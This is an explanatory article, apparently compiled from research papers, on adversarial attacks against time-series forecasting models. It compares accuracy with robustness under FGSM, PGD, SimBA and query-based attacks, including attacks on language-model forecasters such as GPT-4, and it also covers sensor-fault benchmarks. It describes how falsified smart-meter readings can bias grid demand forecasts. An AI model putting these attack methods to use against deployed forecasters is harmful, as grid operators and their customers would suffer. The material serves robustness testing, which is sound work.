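# Why accurate forecasting models can be easy to attack, and how to test them under a stated threat model

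## What do clean accuracy and adversarial robustness measure?

A forecasting model estimates future values of a quantity from its past values. Electricity companies use such models to decide how much power to generate or buy, and people in finance, healthcare and telecommunications use them for similar planning. Developers usually choose between models by comparing their average error on data held back from training. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its forecasts accurate when someone deliberately alters the input. A tester can measure both accuracy and robustness on the same data, and a model that does well on one may do badly on the other.

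In a power grid, for example, smart meters report consumption to a local control centre, where a model forecasts demand. The operator uses the forecast to place market bids and schedule batteries. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls or impersonates some of the meters and can query the forecaster without seeing its internals. This attacker can bias the forecast by sending slightly wrong readings, and the operator may then place wrong market orders or cut off customers needlessly. Attackers can take over smart meters through their communication links and change the consumption data, according to the review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023).

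Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, measured the effect for one household. In two striking cases from the test data, altering the inputs lowered the model's forecast for one hour from 2.10 to 0.37 kW and raised it for another from 4.51 to 6.94 kW. Over the whole test set, the same attack raised the model's root mean squared error by 25.9%.

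### Clean error

Write x for the input window, meaning the L most recent readings, and y for the H values that come next, where H is the horizon. A forecaster is a function f that turns x into a forecast ŷ = f(x) with H values. The two usual measures of its error on one window are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

MSE = (1/H) · Σₕ (ŷₕ − yₕ)²

MAE = (1/H) · Σₕ |ŷₕ − yₕ|

If a forecast over a three-hour horizon misses by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 kW, the MAE is 0.2 kW and the MSE is 0.06 kW². The largest miss accounts for two thirds of the MAE but eight ninths of the MSE, because MSE gives much more weight to occasional large errors. The RMSE is the square root of the MSE, so it is in kilowatts.

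Clean error is the average of such a measure over all windows in an unaltered test set. A series of T readings yields T − L − H + 1 overlapping windows (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026, *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*). The average covers only windows that occurred, so it does not directly measure the error on a window whose readings each differ from those of a real one by 0.1 kW.

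### From misclassified images to bad forecasts

Research on such near-copies grew rapidly with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could change a classifier's answer by altering a picture in ways people could hardly see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. They computed the alterations with an optimisation procedure, which reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. Some of the examples also caused errors in networks other than the one they were computed for.

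A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the fast gradient sign method, a way to find the changes with much less computation. Researchers then applied these methods to forecasting. According to Su and colleagues, the early attacks simply replaced the image with a time series and the classification loss with squared error. Researchers have since attacked wind power forecasts and, more recently, time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many datasets and forecast new series without further training.

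Classification has a clear definition of a wrong answer that does not carry over to forecasting. A classifier's internal output can shift a good deal without changing the class (*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, 2018), and only a change of class counts as a failure. Forecasting is a regression task, where the output is a number and practically every forecast is wrong to some degree, so an attacker has no boundary to cross. Because regression lacks "natural margins", *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) defines an adversarial example by the size of the deviation it causes. Reporting a success rate for attacks on a forecaster therefore requires choosing a threshold first.

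Another difference, central to *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018), is that a classifier should ignore small input changes, whereas a regression model should respond to them somewhat. If a household used 0.1 kW more in the past hour, the forecast for the next hour should probably rise. A forecaster that always returned the same number would be impossible to manipulate but useless. A useful forecaster therefore needs some sensitivity, which is the distance the forecast moves per unit of change in the input.

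### Adversarial error

The standard definition comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it for classifiers. It needs a set S of changes that the attacker may make to the input. With L now standing for the loss, for instance the MSE of one window, the two errors are:

Clean error = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Adversarial error = E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

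Here δ is a list of changes, one for each reading, and E is the average over windows. The outcome y does not change, because the attacker falsifies the record of past consumption but does not affect future consumption. The second formula takes the worst case within each window and then averages over windows. Since S normally includes making no change, adversarial error cannot be lower than clean error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states the same inequality for classifiers.

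To illustrate the contrast, suppose a small model takes a window of five readings, 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.3 kW, and forecasts the next value as a weighted sum with weights 0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The forecast is 2.25 kW. If the true value is 2.15 kW, the squared error is 0.01. Now suppose each reading can change by up to 0.1 kW.

- If a coin toss decides whether each reading goes up or down by 0.1 kW, the changes largely cancel, and the expected squared error is 0.0174.
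- If an attacker lowers the second reading and raises the other four, every change pushes the forecast the same way. It rises by 0.14 to 2.39 kW, and the squared error is 0.0576.

So random faults of this size multiply the squared error by 1.7 on average, while the worst possible fault of the same size multiplies it by 5.8.

In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) describe adversarial robustness as a model's ability to maintain high predictive performance under attack, relative to unaltered data. The measured loss of performance depends on which time steps are averaged. They report error increases of up to 2.42 times on household power data while altering fewer than 10% of time steps, but they compute the error under attack only on the altered steps. An average over the whole series would be lower.

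### The size of a change

The set S usually contains all changes up to a maximum size, called the perturbation budget, ε. Three measures of size are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any reading. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 "norm" is the number of readings changed, however large the changes are. The table shows all three measures for two changes to the five-value window above.

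| Change to the five readings (kW) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 | Shift in forecast (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 5 | +0.14 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, +0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 | +0.18 |

The two changes have the same ℓ2 size, but the second does more damage because it falls entirely on the reading with the largest weight. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 rules out the second change, while an ℓ0 budget of one reading permits it and rules out the first. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) links the choice of norm to the checks that a grid operator runs on incoming data, since an attacker wants to stay below what those checks detect. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines two budgets, capping both the share of time steps changed and the size of each change.

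The value of ε means little without the scale of the data. Researchers commonly rescale a series before testing, and an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of the full range if the series was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but a tenth of a standard deviation if it was rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

### Finding a damaging change

For a weighted sum, anyone can read the worst change off the weights. For a neural network the attacker has to search, and most methods search with the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss grows as each reading increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

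δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The symbol ∇ₓ L is the gradient with respect to the input window. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry (or zero, if the entry is zero), and ε sets the size of the step, so each reading moves by the full ℓ∞ budget in whichever direction increases the loss. With squared error the gradient is:

∇ₓ L = (2/H) · Σₕ (ŷₕ − yₕ) · ∇ₓ ŷₕ

The first factor in the sum is the current miss at step h of the horizon, and the second is the sensitivity of that step's forecast to each reading. In the five-value example, the miss is +0.1, so the gradient is 0.2 times the weights. Its signs are plus, minus, plus, plus, plus, matching the worst change found above. FGSM finds this change in one step because the forecaster is linear. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the inputs move, so one long step can end far from the worst point.

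Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)) )

Here xₖ is the altered window after k steps and α is the step size, normally smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π brings the window back into the allowed set. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it clips every reading to within ε of its original value. Nguyen and Raff compare one FGSM step of 0.1 with ten PGD steps of 0.025 clipped at 0.1. Both attacks have the same allowed set, so any difference in damage comes from how well each attack searches it.

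PGD usually starts from a random point near the original window. The basic iterative method, which Mode and Hoque tested alongside FGSM, starts from the original window instead. With the same ε, FGSM raised the RMSE of their convolutional network by 19.9%, and the iterative method raised it by the 25.9% mentioned earlier. Measured adversarial error depends on the strength of the attack, so neither figure need be the true maximum.

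Both formulas also require y, which is not yet known when the forecast is made. A tester can get y from historical data, but a live attacker cannot, so Zhang and colleagues substitute the model's forecast from the unaltered input.

Researchers sort attacks by what the attacker knows and wants, two parts of the threat model that a tester should write down before starting. The usual terms, which Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) define in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, are these:

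- In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly.
- In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and works from the model's answers to queries or from a substitute model.
- An untargeted attack tries to make the forecast as wrong as possible in any direction.
- A targeted attack tries to bring the forecast close to values that the attacker has chosen.

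Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, add a semi-targeted attack for regression, which does as much damage as possible while keeping the forecast between bounds set by the attacker. They include the bounds because an unrestricted attack may produce a forecast so odd that the operator notices.

### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely the ranking of several models by clean error matches their ranking by adversarial error. It ranges from −1 to 1. The figures below are invented for illustration, and rank 1 is the lowest error.

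| Model | Clean MSE | Clean rank | Adversarial MSE | Adversarial rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 0.32 | 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.35 | 3 | 0.72 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.41 | 4 | 0.66 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The difference between a model's two ranks is d, and the squared differences add up to 14. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1)) = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4

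A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means they are exactly reversed, and values near 0 mean that one ranking is little help in predicting the other. Here the correlation is mildly negative, and the most accurate model on clean data is the worst under attack.

The same calculation can be applied to real results. Chen and colleagues forecast electricity load in Switzerland with three neural networks and let a black-box attacker change the temperature inputs by up to 4°F. On clean data, the mean absolute percentage errors were 1.68% for a feed-forward network, 1.58% for a recurrent network and 1.51% for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a more elaborate recurrent design. An attack built on a substitute model raised these errors to 12.72%, 9.82% and 9.04%, respectively. The models' ranking is unchanged, so ρ is 1. A second attack, which estimated gradients from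 queries, raised them to 13.09%, 11.68% and 11.87%. The LSTM and the recurrent network swap places in the ranking, so ρ drops to 0.5.

In one sense, the results support the paper's warning that "accuracy may not mean robustness", because three accurate models all failed badly. They are much weaker evidence about whether ranking models by accuracy also ranks them by robustness. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in six, and even with four models they would match one time in 24. Spearman's ρ also ignores the size of the gaps between models. The swap under the second attack depends on a difference of 0.19 percentage points, which retraining either network might reverse.

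## Do models keep their ranking under gradient-based attacks?

Models sometimes keep their ranking. In a comparison of pretrained forecasters, the model with the lowest clean error on most datasets had the highest error on every dataset under attack. In a comparison of forecasters trained separately on each dataset, with tighter limits on the attacker, the ranking by MSE stayed the same on two of three datasets. Neither paper reports a rank correlation, but both list clean errors beside the results under attack, so readers can calculate one.

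### Six pretrained forecasters

Zhang and colleagues attacked six time-series foundation models: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. They used the released parameters without further training and tested on eight datasets, covering road traffic, web services, electricity, weather, sales, solar power and births. Each model read the 128 most recent values. The figures below come from the paper's first version, dated May 2025.

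The attacker could alter the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the input window and move each reading by up to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the window's variance. The published results are averages over all sixteen combinations. These budgets are generous, since the largest lets the attacker move every reading by a full standard deviation in a series with a standard deviation of 1.

The white-box attack was PGD with 300 steps. It worked on only four of the six models, because Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins, which blocks the gradient. The team also ran a black-box method, SimBA (simple black-box attack), on all six. SimBA takes a list of patterns and adds a small amount of one pattern to the input. If the forecast gets worse, it keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting the pattern, and if that fails too, it moves on to the next one.

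The error measure is the normalised MAE, which divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute true values, so a forecast of zero at every step scores 1. Zhang and colleagues report relative degradation, which is the rise in error under attack divided by the clean error. Under PGD, it was between 15 and 49 for TimesFM, depending on the dataset, and between 0.04 and 1.63 for TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai.

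Multiplying each clean error by one plus the relative degradation gives an approximate adversarial error. This assumes both errors are measured against the true values. The paper's pseudocode measures them against the model's own clean forecast, which would make the clean error zero and the relative degradation meaningless. The table shows the clean error, the error under PGD, and the correlation ρ between the two rankings. Tied models each get the average of their ranks.

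| Dataset | TimesFM | TimeMoE | UniTS | Moirai | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop Seattle (traffic) | 0.07 → 2.0 | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.18 | 0.77 |
| BizITObs-L2C (web services) | 0.91 → 14.2 | 1.22 → 1.49 | 1.04 → 1.49 | 1.19 → 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Electricity | 0.27 → 7.6 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.35 | −0.94 |
| ETT1 (transformers) | 0.23 → 7.7 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.20 → 0.32 | 0.27 → 0.71 | 0.60 |
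| Hierarchical Sales | 0.80 → 37 | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.83 → 2.04 | 1.29 → 2.79 | −0.40 |
| Jena Weather | 0.05 → 2.0 | 0.06 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.21 → 0.34 | −0.21 |
| Solar | 0.36 → 17.9 | 0.41 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.56 | 0.41 → 0.84 | −0.95 |
| US Births | 0.02 → 0.6 | 0.04 → 0.07 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.11 |

Among these four models, TimesFM has the lowest clean error, or ties for it, on six of the eight datasets. Under PGD, it has the highest error on all eight. Its error under attack is far higher than that of forecasting zero at every step on every dataset except US Births, where even the attacked forecasts have errors below 1. Someone who chose TimesFM for its accuracy would have picked the worst of the four models against an attacker with access to the parameters.

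The average of the eight correlations is about −0.2, but without TimesFM it is about +0.2. The three remaining models per dataset are too few to conclude much. The results show that TimesFM, an accurate forecaster, is extremely fragile, but they don't support the idea that accurate forecasters are fragile in general.

TimesFM was also the easiest model to steer. A targeted test used PGD to push the forecast toward an altered copy of itself, such as a flipped, doubled or slowly drifting version. On average over budgets and datasets, the attack closed between 58% and 80% of the gap to the target for TimesFM and between 32% and 64% for Moirai. For UniTS, the figure ranged from 45% down to −76%, so some attempts moved the forecast further from the target.

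### The same models under a black-box attack

SimBA did much less damage to TimesFM than PGD did, raising its error by 1 to 4 times the clean error. But it did more damage than PGD to TimeMoE on all eight datasets, which suggests that PGD missed the most damaging input changes for that model.

With all six models, ρ between clean error and error under SimBA, a black-box attack, is positive on every dataset, ranging from 0.03 to 0.82 with an average of about 0.5. For the four models in the table above, the average is only about 0.1. Most of the difference comes from TabPFN-TS, which has the highest clean error on seven of the eight datasets and is last or second to last under attack on all of them. Adding one clearly weak model to a comparison can raise ρ a good deal, but this increase doesn't help a user choose among the good models.

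A single rank correlation can hide how much of the models' order stays the same under attack. On the web services dataset, the order from lowest to highest clean error is TimesFM, UniTS, Chronos, Moirai, TimeMoE, TabPFN-TS. Under SimBA, TimesFM drops from first to last and the other five keep their order. The rank correlation ρ between clean and attacked error is 0.14 for all six models and 1 when TimesFM is excluded.

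SimBA raised TimesFM's error by the largest proportion on every dataset, and TabPFN-TS's by the second largest. TimesFM is usually the most accurate of the six models and TabPFN-TS usually the least accurate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate models are often more vulnerable, and they name TimesFM and Moirai as the strong performers. TabPFN-TS is a counterexample in their results. They suggest that it may generalise poorly to altered inputs because its core was not trained for forecasting. UniTS is a second counterexample, since it had the lowest error under SimBA on all eight datasets and the lowest or joint lowest clean error on three.

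In the clean results, the normalised MAE and RMSE for Moirai and TabPFN-TS are identical to two decimals on all eight datasets. The two measures can match this closely only if all the errors are about the same size, and they usually differ for the other four models. A copying error in one of the columns seems more likely. If so, Moirai's true MAE is probably lower than the printed figure, and its clean rank may be better than the table suggests. Ranking by RMSE instead, for example, moves Moirai from third to second of the four models on the web services data.

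### Larger models and longer input windows

Zhang and colleagues also compared different sizes of the same model, which removes some of the differences in design. Larger versions generally degraded more under PGD. The exception was TimesFM, whose 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter version. The team attributes this to the larger version's weak performance on clean data. Size had no consistent effect under SimBA.

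In this test, a longer input window improved clean accuracy but made the model easier to attack. When the attacker could alter half the window, going from 128 to 512 readings increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. One reason may be that the attacker could alter 256 readings instead of 64.

Su and colleagues found the opposite when they attacked another model, a recurrent forecaster called SegRNN, on electricity transformer data. The error under attack fell as they lengthened the window from 48 to 120 readings. Their attacker could also alter more readings in a longer window, so the number of readings cannot be the whole explanation. The two experiments cover different models and window lengths that barely overlap, and nobody seems to have run both under the same conditions.

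### Four forecasters under a 10% budget

The main experiment by Su and colleagues gives the best evidence that models can keep their ranking under attack. They trained four types of model on each dataset: FreTS, built from fully connected layers; SegRNN, a recurrent network; TimesNet, a convolutional network; and iTransformer, which uses the attention mechanism found in language models. Each model took 96 values as input and predicted the next 96. The attacker could change each input value by up to 10%.

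The team also required the attacker to change a reading by the same amount in every window that contains it, a restriction that most earlier studies had left out. Forecasting windows overlap, so with a window length of 96, one reading can appear in 96 different inputs. An ordinary attack treats each window separately and may raise a reading in one window and lower it in the next, but a real attacker who falsifies a meter reading can enter only one value.

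Their own attack, MI-TGAM, handles this by computing the gradient for every window and adding up the entries that belong to the same reading. It then moves that reading in the direction of the sum, with some momentum from earlier steps, and clips the result to the budget. After ten rounds, it produces one altered series instead of thousands of conflicting windows. The team adapted eight other attacks to the restriction by randomly picking one of the conflicting changes for each reading, and all eight did less damage than MI-TGAM.

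The table gives MSE before and after MI-TGAM. The last two columns compare the clean ranking with the rankings by adversarial error and relative degradation, respectively.

| Dataset | SegRNN | iTransformer | FreTS | TimesNet | ρ, adversarial error | ρ, relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 0.377 → 0.416 | 0.398 → 0.431 | 0.411 → 0.454 | 0.446 → 0.508 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Electricity | 0.206 → 0.237 | 0.154 → 0.240 | 0.195 → 0.225 | 0.259 → 0.322 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
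| Traffic | 0.694 → 0.722 | 0.412 → 0.459 | 0.564 → 0.613 | 0.611 → 0.705 | 1 | −0.4 |

On ETT, the electricity transformer data, the four models rank in the same order by error before and after the attack. Ranking them by relative degradation changes the order to iTransformer (8.1%), FreTS (10.5%), SegRNN (10.6%) and TimesNet (13.8%). SegRNN drops from first to third, though it is only 0.1 percentage points behind FreTS. On Traffic, SegRNN has the highest error before and after the attack, but its error rises least, by 4.0%, so the choice of score determines whether it ranks as the least or the most robust of the four.

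The exception is Electricity, where the attack raised iTransformer's MSE by 55.6%, compared with 14.8% to 24.2% for the other models, and moved it from first place to third. By MAE, iTransformer stayed first with 0.313, just ahead of FreTS with 0.319. The attack removed most of iTransformer's lead, and the remaining differences are so small that the order depends on whether MSE or MAE is used. The two measures also disagree on Traffic, where the order holds by MSE, but SegRNN and TimesNet swap second and third place by MAE.

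The drop on Electricity also depended on the strength of the attack. None of the eight weaker attacks raised iTransformer's MSE by more than 8.7% or changed the MSE order of the four models, so a tester who had used only those attacks would have reported a stable ranking.

Su and colleagues also ran black-box tests in which they computed the changes on one model and applied them to the other three. MI-TGAM preserved the MSE order in all twelve comparisons (four source models on three datasets). But it raised MSE by an average of only 6.5% on ETT, 8.0% on Electricity and 2.1% on Traffic. Increases this small are unlikely to change the order when the models' errors already differ by more.

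Without the restriction on overlapping windows, FGSM raised TimesNet's MSE on Traffic by 86%, compared with 3.8% with the restriction. The strongest unrestricted attack more than doubled the error. The team did not attack the other three models directly without the restriction, so the stable ranking on Traffic has been shown only for an attacker who must enter a single consistent series.

### Language models as forecasters

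*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared more models than either of the other studies, but with a weaker attacker. Four of its eight forecasters used LLMTime, a method that writes past values as a string of digits and has a language model continue it. The language models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral, all since superseded. The other four forecasters were Time-LLM, which translates a series into a form that a language model can process; TimeGPT, which is pretrained on time series; iTransformer; and TimesNet. iTransformer and TimesNet were trained on the full training data for each dataset, Time-LLM on 10% of it, and LLMTime and TimeGPT on none.

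The attacker could only query the model, and could change each reading by up to 2% of the dataset's mean. The attack estimates a gradient instead of computing it. It adds a small random signal to the input and checks whether the forecast moves towards a chosen target, here pure noise. Depending on the result, it then shifts every reading up or down by the full amount allowed. The check produces a single number, so one round shows only whether one random pattern of ups and downs helps or hurts, which is far less information than PGD gets from a true gradient.

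Even so, the attack usually did more harm than random noise of the same strength. MSE was higher under the attack in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. It was higher under noise in four, three of which involved iTransformer or TimesNet. In the other two, the MSEs were equal to three decimals.

The ranking by MSE survived on four of the five datasets. Between clean error and error under attack, ρ is 0.92 and 0.81 on the two transformer datasets and 0.90 on both the weather and the exchange-rate data. A random ordering of eight models would reach 0.81 less than one time in forty. The fifth dataset, road traffic in Istanbul, gives 0.10:

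| Forecaster | Clean MSE | MSE with noise | MSE under attack | Rank, clean → attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime, GPT-4 | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 | 1 → 6 |
| LLMTime, Mistral | 0.826 | 1.054 | 1.744 | 2 → 7 |
| LLMTime, GPT-3.5 | 0.837 | 0.882 | 0.955 | 3 → 1 |
| LLMTime, LLaMa 2 | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.994 | 4 → 2 |
| Time-LLM | 0.995 | 1.123 | 1.161 | 5 → 5 |
| iTransformer | 1.081 | 1.103 | 1.097 | 6 → 3 |
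| TimesNet | 1.095 | 1.103 | 1.155 | 7 → 4 |
| TimeGPT | 1.890 | 1.848 | 1.918 | 8 → 8 |

Under the attack, the two most accurate forecasters fell to sixth and seventh place. The MSE rose by 76% for GPT-4 and 111% for Mistral, but by only 14% for GPT-3.5 and 12% for LLaMa 2, which were used in the same way. Random noise of the same strength raised the error by 10% for GPT-4 and 28% for Mistral. It largely preserved the ranking (rank correlation ρ = 0.80), so a test with random noise would have missed the change in ranking caused by the attack.

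Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than iTransformer and TimesNet. The Istanbul results for GPT-4 and Mistral fit this conclusion, but TimeGPT, which they count as a language model, does not fit well. Its MSE rose by less than 2% on the Istanbul data and on one of the transformer datasets, no more than iTransformer's. On exchange rates it rose by 126%, compared with 44% for iTransformer and 11% for TimesNet. Robustness seems to depend less on the type of model than on the combination of model and data.

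### Strength of the evidence

For someone choosing a forecaster, the most accurate model's rank under attack matters more than the full ranking. The last column below gives the number of datasets on which the model with the lowest clean error, or one tied for it, also had the lowest error under attack. Errors are normalised MAE for PGD and SimBA, and MSE for the other two attacks.

| Attack | Models | Datasets | Range of ρ | Most accurate model still best |
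|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4 | 8 | −0.95 to 0.77 | 2 of 8 |
| SimBA | 6 | 8 | 0.03 to 0.82 | 3 of 8 |
| MI-TGAM | 4 | 3 | 0.4 to 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Query-based attack on language models | 8 | 5 | 0.10 to 0.92 | 3 of 5 |

The attacks in these rows can't be compared directly because each study measures the budget differently, by the variance of the window, the value of each reading, or the mean of the dataset. The general pattern is still plausible. Rankings held best where attacks added little error, and changed where an attack raised the error of one or two models much more than the rest. Zhang and colleagues did increase the budget step by step for six models under SimBA, and the results varied with the data. Moirai, for instance, stayed stable on US Births but deteriorated badly on web services.

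With only four models, or the three networks that Chen and colleagues tested, the two rankings can easily match by coincidence. Adding datasets helps less than it seems to, because the pretrained models are the same on all of them. If TimesFM has a weakness that PGD can exploit, it will show up in all eight datasets, so the eight results are not independent evidence.

The studies show that low clean error does not protect a forecaster from attack. TimesFM alone is enough to show this, and GPT-4 and Mistral on the Istanbul data are further examples. Showing that accuracy itself makes a forecaster easier to attack would require many models that differ in accuracy and little else. The models in the existing comparisons also differ in architecture, training data and size, and one of them, UniTS, was both fairly accurate and hard to attack.

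## Do clean rankings predict behaviour under sensor faults?

Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that rankings by clean error hold when sensor faults do little damage and can fail when faults do a lot. The model that is most accurate on clean data is often not the best one under faults, though in the benchmark with milder faults it is never far behind. Sensors that drift, freeze or drop out alter a forecaster's input history much as an attacker would, except that nobody has searched for the most damaging change. Faults therefore help test whether clean rankings break down only under attack.

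### Four kinds of fault

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on six datasets of transformer readings, electricity load and weather. The models range from one that repeats the last reading to the pretrained TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai. Each reads 336 values and predicts the next 96. The benchmark has four kinds of fault, called modes, each at five levels of severity:

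- **Time-warped shock:** one series shows a brief spike, burst or shift, and its timing is distorted too, as when a buffer delays the readings.
- **Dependency fracture:** series that normally move together respond to a shared event with the wrong timing, strength or direction, although each looks plausible by itself.
- **Regime-transition missingness:** the history takes on a new trend, seasonal pattern and volatility, and blocks of readings go missing around the change.
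- **Cascading failure:** one sensor drifts, saturates or sticks, its error spreads to dependent series after a delay, and those series then lose readings as well.

Zhao and colleagues call the first two modes observation-level, because only the readings are wrong, and the other two mechanism-level, because they imitate a change in the system that produces the data. But all four modes alter only the input, and the benchmark compares the forecast with the original future values, so a model that follows the new trend scores badly. The third mode therefore tests how well a model ignores a false change of regime rather than how well it copes with a real one.

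The benchmark also aims to place each fault in a stretch of the window that matters to the forecast. It identifies these stretches partly by hiding one at a time and measuring how far a reference model's forecast moves. This makes the faults harsher than randomly placed ones, but much less targeted than an attack computed against the model under test.

### Small and large disturbances

The table gives the median rise in MSE across all models, datasets and severities, and the correlation between the models' rankings by clean error and by faulted error.

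| Mode | Median rise in MSE | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | 3.7% | 0.925 |
| Dependency fracture | 0.1% | 0.952 |
| Regime-transition missingness | about 18,000% | 0.032 |
| Cascading failure | about 1,400% | 0.055 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that clean error is a good guide to how models perform under observation-level faults but is almost uninformative under mechanism-level ones. The first result is unsurprising, because the models' clean MSEs range from 0.449 to 1.238 and a 0.1% rise can't reorder models that far apart.

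The second half is harder to interpret because the mechanism-level faults are also very large. The Naive forecaster repeats the last reading, so its error roughly measures how far the faults moved that reading. Averaged over all four modes, its root mean squared error grows from 1.1 to 11.4, and even at the mildest severity it is 3.5. A simple range check might reject many such readings before they reached a model. The benchmark has no small mechanism-level faults, so its results cannot separate the effect of the kind of fault from the effect of its size.

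The correlations near zero also depend somewhat on which models take part. Without the three pretrained models, they are 0.21 and 0.19. A selection of individual results shows how differently the models behave:

| Model | Clean MSE (rank) | Faulted MSE, all modes (rank) | Median rise, regime-transition mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 (1) | 21.6 (4) | 15,300% |
| TimesFM | 0.516 (2) | 162.7 (20) | 87,200% |
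| iTransformer | 0.529 (3) | 83.2 (11) | 38,000% |
| Chronos | 0.613 (11) | 165.6 (21) | 69,000% |
| GRU | 0.680 (12) | 0.775 (1) | 26% |
| LSTM | 0.733 (14) | 0.780 (2) | 9% |

iTransformer is third on clean data and last in the benchmark's robustness ranking, which uses median relative degradation. By average faulted MSE it is eleventh. The benchmark's headline correlation of −0.544 between accuracy and robustness uses the same relative measure, and ranking the models by faulted MSE instead gives a value close to zero.

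All three pretrained models are fragile under sensor faults, but only TimesFM is near the top on clean data. Chronos ranks eleventh and Moirai thirteenth, so Zhao and colleagues' description of the pretrained models as the most accurate and the most fragile overstates the accuracy of two of them. N-BEATS, a network of fully connected layers, has the lowest clean error and the fourth-lowest error under faults, so high accuracy on clean data does not always come with fragility.

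The LSTM and the GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) barely degrade. One likely reason is that both keep their internal state within a fixed range, which limits how far even an absurd input can move the forecast. Their training may also have left them responding only weakly to their input, which would make them hard to disturb. Every trained neural network got at most ten passes through the data at one learning rate, and the two recurrent networks' fairly high errors on clean data are consistent with a weak response. Zhao and colleagues think that more tuning is unlikely to change the pattern, but they did not test this.

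### Three scores instead of one

In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) used milder faults and trained their models more thoroughly, with up to 40 settings per model and up to 200 training passes. Their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, covers air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine at Penmanshiel in Scotland, the electricity transformer dataset ETTh1, and road traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. Models forecast one series six hours ahead in the first two tasks and every series 96 hours ahead in the other two.

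The benchmark applies eight faults, one at a time. Four change the values by adding a constant offset, damping the signal, adding random noise or inserting a single spike. Two stretch or compress time. The last two repeat an old reading, either on some series (a stuck sensor) or on all of them (missing data). Severity varies at random from zero to a fixed maximum, which is 0.75 standard deviations for the offset and 7.5 for the spike. Except for missing data, a fault affects at most about half of the series.

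Windmann and colleagues report three quantities for each model:

- Clean MSE is the error on unaltered inputs.
- Worst-scenario error is the MSE under whichever of the eight faults hurts that model most, averaged over severities.
- Worst-scenario degradation is the worst-scenario error divided by clean MSE. A value of 1 means no loss, and 1.5 corresponds to a relative degradation of 50%.

Degradation alone does not show which model forecasts better during a fault. On the Traffic dataset, a simple rule that repeats the previous day is less sensitive to faults than PatchTST, an attention-based model, with a degradation of 1.21 against 1.68. But the rule has a much higher clean error, so its worst-scenario error is 1.54, about twice PatchTST's 0.76.

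The next table lists the best of the seven forecasters by each measure. The last two columns show how the ranking by clean MSE correlates with the rankings by worst-scenario error and by degradation.

| Dataset | Lowest clean MSE | Lowest worst-scenario error | Lowest degradation | ρ, error | ρ, degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | GRU | GRU | TSMixer | 0.11 | −0.54 |
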